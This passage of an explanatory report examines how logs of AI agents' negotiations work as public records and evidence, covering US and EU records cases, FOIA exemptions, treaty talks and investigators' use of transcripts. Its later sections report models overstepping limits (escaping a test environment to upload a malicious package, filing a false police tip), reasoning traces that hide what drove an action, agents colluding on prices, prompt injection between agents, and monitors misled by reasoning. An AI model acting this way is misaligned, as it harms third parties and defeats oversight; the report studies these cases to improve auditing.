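Section 2911 doesn't fit software well. It covers officers and employees, and an AI agent is neither. It also defines electronic messages as systems for "communicating between individuals". If the agency's agent accepted the price of $410 through a form on the supplier's website, it probably wouldn't break the rule. The acceptance would still be a federal record that the agency had to preserve, but the 20-day deadline wouldn't apply.

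Twenty days is also much longer than software needs to copy a message. Section 2912 would be a better basis for a rule on agents, because it directs the Archivist to regulate how agencies capture electronic messages and, where practicable, other electronic records.

### The Signal group chat

In March 2025, senior US officials discussed airstrikes in Yemen in a group chat on Signal, an encrypted app that can delete messages automatically. The group's 19 members included Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and, by accident, the editor of *The Atlantic*. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Secretary of Defense’s Reported Use of a Commercially Available* (2025) explains that the Pentagon could provide only some of Hegseth's messages because Signal had deleted others, so investigators had to rely partly on the magazine's published transcript. They found that Hegseth and his office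 had not kept the conversations as official records. According to Law & Crime, the finding cited the 20-day rule.

American Oversight, a watchdog group, sued Hegseth, four other agency heads and the National Archives. In June 2025, Judge James Boasberg largely denied its request for a preliminary injunction, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *American Oversight v. Hegseth* (2025). He ruled on four requests:

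- **Better recordkeeping policies.** Boasberg refused to order these. Each agency already had a written policy that required staff to copy such messages, and American Oversight had alleged deletions by only one person in each agency.
- **Recovery of deleted messages.** He refused this too, because American Oversight had itself argued that nobody could recover them.
- **A direct order to preserve the remaining chats.** He concluded that this remedy wasn't available in a suit of this kind.
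- **Enforcement of the duty to report.** He granted this for messages that still existed. The agency heads had to tell the acting Archivist about records at risk of deletion, and the acting Archivist had to ask the Attorney General to act.

The acting Archivist was Marco Rubio, who was also Secretary of State and a member of the chat. The Attorney General could decline Rubio's request, so even American Oversight's partial win didn't guarantee that the messages would survive.

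The court never reached a final decision on whether the officials had broken the Federal Records Act. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Cabinet, Nonprofit End Suit Aiming to Recover Signal Chat* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case on May 1, 2026, at both sides' request. The dismissal was with prejudice, so American Oversight can't bring the same claims again.

Boasberg's reasoning may help people challenge how an agency sets up its AI agents. Outsiders can sue over an agency's inadequate recordkeeping policy, but not over an employee's breach of an adequate one. He distinguished the Signal chats from an earlier case in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a policy of deleting former lower-level employees' email accounts 30 days after they left. A setting that deletes every purchasing agent's messages after a day looks more like that policy than like one official's use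 of Signal. An outsider could probably challenge the setting, but would have to find out about it before the messages were gone.

A separate law, the Presidential Records Act, covers the president and close advisers, and the government is contesting it in court. CREW's *Judge rules Trump White House must comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026), a press release from one of the groups that brought the case, reports that a judge ordered officials in May to follow the Act and preserve texts, including Signal messages. An appeals court heard arguments in October, and the judges pressed the government's lawyer on the limits of the president's authority, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*. The dispute may extend to AI, since two leading House Democrats have asked for records of the president's chatbot use (Dille, 2026, *Trump's AI chatbot conversations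 may have to be preserved as presidential records*).

### The Pfizer texts

The European case is closer to the chair purchase because the messages were between a public official and a supplier. In 2021 the *New York Times* reported that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had exchanged texts with Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, while the EU was negotiating to buy up to 1.8 billion doses of Covid vaccine. Matina Stevi, a journalist at the newspaper, requested the texts under the EU's law on access to documents. The Commission replied that it didn't have any.

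The EU's General Court annulled that refusal on May 14, 2025, in *Stevi and The New York Times v Commission*. Courts normally presume that an institution is telling the truth when it denies having a document, but a requester can rebut the presumption with relevant and consistent evidence. The newspaper's interviews with von der Leyen and Bourla rebutted it, so the Commission had to credibly explain why it couldn't find the texts. It had not explained where it had searched, whether the texts had been deleted, or whether von der Leyen had changed phones. It also had not plausibly explained why it thought the texts were too unimportant to keep.

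The court didn't order the Commission to release the texts, decide whether they still existed, or rule that officials must keep every text they send. The Commission didn't appeal. That summer it told the newspaper again that it had no texts to release, explaining that von der Leyen's chief of staff had looked at them in 2021 and concluded that they didn't need to be kept.

If a public body said it had no messages from its purchasing agent, a requester in the EU could rebut the denial with the supplier's copy, an invoice or a trace identifier. The public body would then have to explain its search, but the rebuttal couldn't recover lost messages.

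### Asking for an agent's log

Government agencies may keep records without having to release them. Requests to federal agencies fall under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and each state has its own public records law. The Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government’s conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (September 2026) reported that no court had yet published a decision applying these laws to officials' conversations with AI chatbots. Texas's transportation department and two cities in Washington state had released such conversations, and the ones from Washington exposed alleged bid-rigging. The federal housing department and the city of Colorado Springs had refused, citing protection for internal deliberations.

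The federal version of that protection, FOIA's Exemption 5, covers only "inter-agency or intra-agency" documents. The chair supplier isn't an agency, and it was bargaining for itself. In 2001 the Supreme Court refused to extend the exemption to outsiders seeking a government benefit for themselves at others' expense, so the agency probably couldn't withhold the messages between the two agents as internal deliberations.

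The supplier might object under Exemption 4, which protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency obtains from others. The exemption could cover the supplier's offers if it normally keeps its prices private. The agency's own bids didn't come from the supplier, so they would qualify only if they revealed something confidential about the supplier.

The record of the $420 ceiling is an internal document. In 1979 the Supreme Court recognized a limited protection for commercial information that the government generates while awarding a contract, but the protection expires when the government awards the contract. To withhold the record after that, the agency would have to argue that the ceiling was part of its deliberations and show that it reasonably foresaw harm from release, for example because it planned to buy more chairs with the same limit.

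| Material | Federal record? | Best argument for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| The agency's bids | Very probably | They reveal the supplier's confidential prices |
| The supplier's offers | Very probably | Exemption 4 |
| The $420 ceiling and its approval | Very probably | Exemption 5, most persuasive before the contract |
| The agency's reasoning traces | Perhaps only if someone uses them | Exemption 5, untested in court |
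| The supplier's private instructions | No, because the agency never had them | None needed |

Reasoning traces are a difficult case for Exemption 5. Courts protect deliberations mainly so that officials will give frank advice without worrying about publicity. That concern doesn't apply to an AI model, which has no career at risk, and this favors releasing its traces. But a trace may repeat what officials wrote in the agent's instructions, and the case for protecting those passages is stronger.

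### Logs that only a contractor has

If an AI vendor stores the agency's logs, someone who requests them under FOIA may not be able to get them. FOIA covers records that a contractor maintains for an agency "for the purposes of records management". A vendor hired to archive the messages would fit that description, but one that keeps logs to debug its own software might not. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that a private research group's data weren't agency records, even though the government had funded the research and had a right to obtain the data.

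The agency can solve this in its contract. Seattle's policy, which MRSC quotes, requires approved vendors to let the city retrieve and export all prompts and outputs. It also says that anything a vendor's AI system generates, uses or stores may be a public record. For a purchasing agent, the contract should also cover messages, approvals and tool calls, and the agency should export them before the vendor would normally delete them.

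### When two states' agents negotiate

A treaty negotiation differs from a purchase because neither side is subject to the other's courts. Suppose two coastal states use AI agents to negotiate fishing quotas. The agents draft a treaty that lets one state catch "12,000 tonnes of cod" in the other's waters, and ministers sign it. The first state weighs its catch after gutting, while the second insists on weighing whole fish. Since gutted cod weigh about 15% less, the first state's reading lets it catch about 14,000 tonnes of whole fish.

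The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties has rules for such disputes. Under Article 31, interpreters start with the ordinary meaning of the words in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Article 32 allows them to consult other material, including the treaty's "preparatory work", to confirm that meaning, or to determine it if the words remain ambiguous or lead to an absurd result. If one agent had proposed "whole weight" and the other had agreed, their messages could decide the case.

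The Convention doesn't define preparatory work, but material that both sides saw is much more persuasive than one side's private notes or its agent's reasoning traces. A partial record may not help much either. In a 1995 dispute between Qatar and Bahrain, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) treated the preparatory work with caution because it was fragmentary.

The Convention also limits what agents can do. Article 7 provides for "a person" to represent a state, so a human should still approve and sign the text. Under Article 47, a state normally can't get out of a treaty by showing that its representative ignored a limit, unless it told the other states about the limit beforehand. If the second state had secretly told its minister to accept no more than 10,000 tonnes, a perfect log of that instruction wouldn't undo the signature.

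### Why neither state can demand the other's log

The International Court of Justice has less power over a state than an American court has over a private company that loses its agent's messages. It can hear a dispute only if both states have consented to its jurisdiction, and even then it can't force a state to hand over documents. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the United Kingdom refused to produce naval orders, citing secrecy. The court noted the refusal but wouldn't infer from it what the orders contained.

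National courts face further barriers to obtaining agent logs. Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations makes an embassy's archives and documents inviolable "at any time and wherever they may be". This probably protects an embassy's agent log even when the log is stored on a commercial server in the host country. A log that belongs to the home country's fisheries ministry isn't part of the embassy's archives, but the general immunity of states would usually protect it from foreign courts.

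States also classify sensitive records under their own laws. In the United States, officials presume that unauthorized disclosure of information received in confidence from a foreign government would damage national security. Agencies could therefore classify much of an agent's log of a confidential negotiation, and FOIA's Exemption 1 would let them withhold the properly classified parts. Classification restricts who can read a record, but the agency must keep the record whether or not it is classified. In the Signal case, Hegseth had authority to decide that his information didn't need classification, but the inspector general still faulted him for not keeping the messages.

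### A record both states could accept

Because neither state can get the other's log afterwards, the two should agree on a shared record before their agents start communicating. This proposal is based partly on the signed copies that two companies could exchange. The record would contain every message and draft that passed between the agents, with each state's signature and the name of the official responsible for its agent. Each state would keep a complete copy, and neither would have to include instructions, reasoning traces or classified material.

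The two states would also have to specify what their agents' signatures on the log mean. In 1994 the ICJ ruled that minutes signed by the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain were a binding international agreement, although Bahrain's minister said he had never intended to conclude one. An agent's signature on a log is less like a treaty than a minister's signature on minutes, but the record should still begin with a statement that the signatures prove only who sent each message, and that nothing binds either state until an authorized person signs the final text.

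A state might later want to prove what instructions it gave its agent, for example to answer an accusation of bad faith. It could give the other state a randomized fingerprint of those instructions at the start, then reveal the text only if it chose to. As with the adviser's timestamped approval, this wouldn't rule out a second set of instructions.

Finally, the states need to agree on when the public may see the shared record. Secrecy during the talks is easy to justify, but permanent secrecy would prevent fishing crews from learning how their government bargained over their quota. The states could release the record after a fixed number of years, or sooner if both consent. They should check that their own access laws let them withhold the record until then, because otherwise one state might have to publish the other's opening offers while their agents are negotiating the next year's quota.

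## How much can a complete transcript show an investigator?

A shared record like the one proposed for the two fishing states would settle what each agent sent. Suppose the adviser and the dealer in the bond trade had such a record and also gave an investigator their agents' instructions, tool calls and reasoning traces, all complete and authentic. The investigator would see that the dealer's agent accepted a bid of 98.40 with the words "Agreed at the last level", but might still not know whether the agent chose vague wording to get 98.60, would do so again, or had done the same to other advisers who never noticed. Messages can also carry meaning that a reader misses.

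### Reasoning traces as evidence of motive

An investigator looking for a motive would naturally check the dealer's reasoning trace. If it contained "keep the price vague so we can book 98.60", that would be strong evidence of a motive. A harmless trace, such as "the client has raised its bid, so accept", would be weaker evidence that there was none, because something can influence a model without appearing in its trace.

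In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to the answer, such as a remark that a professor favored option C. They looked at the cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, very probably because of the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

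Those models are now old, but a recent investigation found a related problem in a much stronger one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a security exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a secret from a fictional company. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Throughout its reasoning, the model described the internet as a simulation.

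Anthropic first accepted this and reported that the model had believed it was in a simulation. To check, researchers showed each tool result from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. In its original reasoning, the model had clearly made that judgment for about 1% of its actions.

The researchers also edited the record just before the model committed to the upload, then let it continue from there many times. When they added stronger signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged that possibility in about 88% of runs, up from 11%. Yet it went beyond its test environment about 45% of the time with or without those signs, which suggests that the stated belief was not the main reason for the action. The belief still had some effect, because the model abandoned its original route to the upload when an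 inserted line stated outright that the system was on the public internet.

Questioning the model afterwards wasn't a reliable solution. When the researchers paused the record and asked whether its actions might cause real harm, the model acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time, and 27% of the time when they described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read. Anthropic now regrets judging what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

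In this extreme incident, the model ran for many hours without its usual safeguards, and Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. Anthropic still trusts reasoning traces and follow-up answers more than its other methods because researchers have more experience interpreting them. For the bond trade, the investigator should read the dealer's trace but give more weight to an admission of a bad motive than to a harmless explanation.

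### Running the negotiation again

The investigator might also give the dealer's agent the same five messages and see how it replies. But a language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the reply may differ from the original. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (Raza, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) lists this "non-repeatability" among the obstacles to compliance auditing.

Turning off the randomness doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab gave a model the same request 1,000 times with the randomness setting at zero and got 80 different answers. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the batch size changes the order of the arithmetic, which slightly changes the rounding. Occasionally this changes a word, and everything after that word can then differ. His team got 1,000 identical answers by rewriting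 the software, which made it slower. A dealer that runs its own model could do the same, but one that rents a model depends on its supplier to do it.

The supplier may also have withdrawn the model, and a price look-up during a rerun will return today's prices, not the ones the agent originally saw. The investigator can feed the agent the recorded replies instead, but these stop making sense once the agent writes something it didn't write the first time. If it originally bid 98.40 and bids 98.30 in the rerun, the investigator can't know how the dealer would have answered.

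Even a faithful rerun shows only one thing the agent might have done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. At that rate, an investigator who reran the test five times would have a 31% chance of seeing no unsanctioned actions, and would need 13 runs for a 95% chance of seeing any.

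The same applies to good behavior. In another incident Anthropic studied, an internal model broke into outside systems but stopped when it realized they were real. When researchers restarted it from earlier points in the record, it continued the attack in most runs. Anyone who read only the original transcript would have thought the model safer than it was.

Many reruns from one point are therefore more useful than a single replay. The investigator could restart the dealer's agent after the fifth message 200 times, then another 200 times without the instruction to "protect our margin". If vague acceptances fell from 30% to 2%, the instruction probably contributed to them. This test requires the same model and the full text it received. The reruns also begin with whatever the agent had already done, and Anthropic notes that earlier bad behavior in a transcript can encourage more.

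### What researchers learned from complete bargaining records

Researchers who run simulated markets have every message, so their experiments indicate how much an investigator could learn from a complete transcript. In one large competition, people from many countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents, and the organizers ran more than 180,000 negotiations between the agents. Vaccaro and colleagues analyzed the full transcripts in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025). They found tactics nobody had assigned, including prompt injection, in which one agent writes text meant to act as instructions to the other. They also found that agents that expressed gratitude and asked questions reached more deals, and that long conversations more often ended without one.

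Transcripts are good for discovering tactics like these, but not for proving that a tactic works. People who wrote friendly prompts may also have written better bargaining strategies. Long conversations may cause deals to fail, or difficult deals may take longer to discuss. To test the effect of tone, for example, an investigator would have to run the same agent in the same negotiation and change only its tone.

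*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), from Microsoft, presents a simulated market built for such controlled experiments. Customers' agents search for businesses, question the businesses' agents, sometimes negotiate, and pay. Because the researchers invented the customers and businesses, they know what each customer wanted and which business suited it best. They can therefore calculate how much better each customer could have done, which is rarely possible with a real log.

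All the tested models strongly favored the first proposal they received. Replying quickly gave 10 to 30 times as much advantage as making a better offer. Suppose the adviser's agent asked five dealers for a price and took the first reply, at 98.40. The transcript would look like a sensible purchase within the limit. An investigator could detect the preference only by comparing many purchases or repeating this one with the replies in a different order.

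### High prices without an agreement

Investigators of price-fixing have traditionally looked for a message in which competitors agree, and agents might write one. Anthropic mentions that Claude Fable 5 rationalized price-fixing in a business test, though it had earlier called the practice unethical. If two dealers' agents agreed in writing not to sell below 98.80, the log would be excellent evidence.

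But pricing software can also reach high prices without exchanging messages. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020) showed this with simple learning programs that could only set prices and observe the results. Their profits were typically 70% to 90% of the way from the fully competitive level to the monopoly level. To find out how the programs kept prices high, the researchers forced one to cut its price. The other cut its own price in response, and both returned to the high price over the next few rounds. A log of ordinary trading might never have shown this retaliation, because neither program normally undercut the other.

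These programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, which makes them a poor guide to most real markets. Language models don't need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pairs of agents based on GPT-4 set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. The agents couldn't communicate, but they could see past prices and keep notes. Their prompts didn't mention collusion, yet they settled on prices well above the competitive level. Agents told to focus on long-run profit charged more than agents that were also told that undercutting a rival increases sales.

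Some evidence also comes from real markets. Assad and colleagues found that where two German gas stations competed, margins rose only after both appeared to have adopted pricing software. They had no records of which stations used the software, so they inferred adoption from changes in how the stations set prices.

US law makes such cases hard to bring. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a firm that independently watches its rivals and follows their prices hasn't agreed to anything. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. On appeal, the customers who sued no longer argued that the hotels had agreed with one another, and the court held that each hotel's own license did not restrain competition.

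California has gone further. Since January 2026, it has specifically prohibited using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It has also made such cases easier to start, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. But this law, too, would probably not cover two agents that competitors built separately and that learn to follow each other's prices.

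EU law covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements, but still requires some contact or coordination. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a firm can't avoid liability by arguing that an algorithm set its prices. In *Eturas* (2016), the operator of a Lithuanian booking system sent travel agencies a message announcing a cap on discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that sending the message didn't by itself prove that an agency knew about it. A signed receipt would show that a dealer's agent had received such a message, but courts have yet to decide whether a company knows what only its agent has read.

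In a pricing case, the logged instructions might include "never undercut the other dealers", and the tool calls would show whether the agent received rivals' private prices. The log could also help a defendant by showing that the agent raised its price because its costs had gone up. A trace that reads "if I cut my price, they will cut theirs" is more ambiguous. It shows that the agent expected retaliation, but a human manager may lawfully reason the same way. Independent price-following is not an agreement, however complete the log, so legislators who want to prohibit it will have to change the legal test.

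### A false tip that two organizations recorded

Clear evidence in a log can also go unread. On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed cases in which Claude had exploited a software flaw, worked around restrictions or submitted sensitive forms on real websites. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal.

In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on random webpages. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and filled in the tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model's claim to have seen "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. The model's instructions prohibited entering personal data or submitting anything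 destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). That was 72 days after the model sent it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports that Anthropic notified the police on October 7, nine days later. The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable".

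Both organizations therefore had a record of the message for more than two months without knowing what it was. Comparing their copies would have revealed nothing, because the copies presumably agreed. The tip also read much like a genuine one, so a search for suspicious words might have missed it. To recognize it, a reviewer had to know that an AI model had written it or notice that the page never described a suspect.

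The spam filter probably prevented a worse outcome. In a negotiation, the counterparty is likely to act on a false statement within seconds. If the dealer's agent had invented a rival buyer at 98.70, the adviser might have paid more long before anyone reviewed the log.

### How much automated review misses

People can't read every transcript. After one of its security incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. A person who spent one minute on each flagged transcript and worked 1,800 hours a year would need 85 years to read them.

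This search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four because it left out transcripts of runs that Anthropic didn't realize had internet access. A better reviewer would have missed the incident too, because it wouldn't have been given those transcripts.

Neither search came with an overall error rate, but there are measurements from narrower tests. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to look for systematic cheating by another on programming tasks. The monitor caught 60% of the cheating when it saw only the actions and 95% when it also saw the reasoning. For lawyers' document reviews, Grossman and Cormack (2011) reported that people working with software found 77% of the relevant documents on average, compared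 with 59% for manual review. That comparison is old, but it shows that human reviewers also miss a lot.

A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it. Anthropic tested new monitors on its incidents and found that they would have missed the PyPI upload, because the model's reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. Anthropic's monitors that block dangerous actions in real time reliably caught the behavior. A dealer could therefore have one reviewer read the trace and another see only the messages and actions, then check any case where they disagree.

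When faults are rare, an automated reviewer can also produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a large company's agents conduct 10,000 negotiations a day and exceed their authority in ten of them. A reviewer that catches 90% of these faults and wrongly flags 1% of the other negotiations would produce about 109 alerts a day, only nine of them real. A compliance team could read 109 transcripts, but after a hundred false alarms its members might start dismissing the real alerts.

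If staff instead read a random 100 of the 10,000 negotiations each day, they have about a 10% chance of reading at least one of that day's ten faults. Over 30 days the chance rises to about 95%, so sampling is a reasonable way to find a recurring fault but a poor way to find a single serious event, which has a 1% chance of being in the sample. Even if staff read 300 random negotiations and find no faults, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1%, or 100 faults a day.

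Staff could in principle estimate how much the software misses by reading a sample of the negotiations it didn't flag. But in this example it misses only one fault a day among nearly 9,900 unflagged negotiations, so they would have to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance of finding one. A quicker test would be to plant known faults, such as practice negotiations in which an agent exceeds its limit or invents a rival buyer, and count how many the software catches, though this measures only the kinds of fault someone thought to plant.

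People also have to check an AI reviewer. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn in the Singapore Consensus that AI developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so human operators may struggle to verify the oversight. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one way to keep a person involved. When Anthropic's classifier detects a model trying to escape a test environment, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human.
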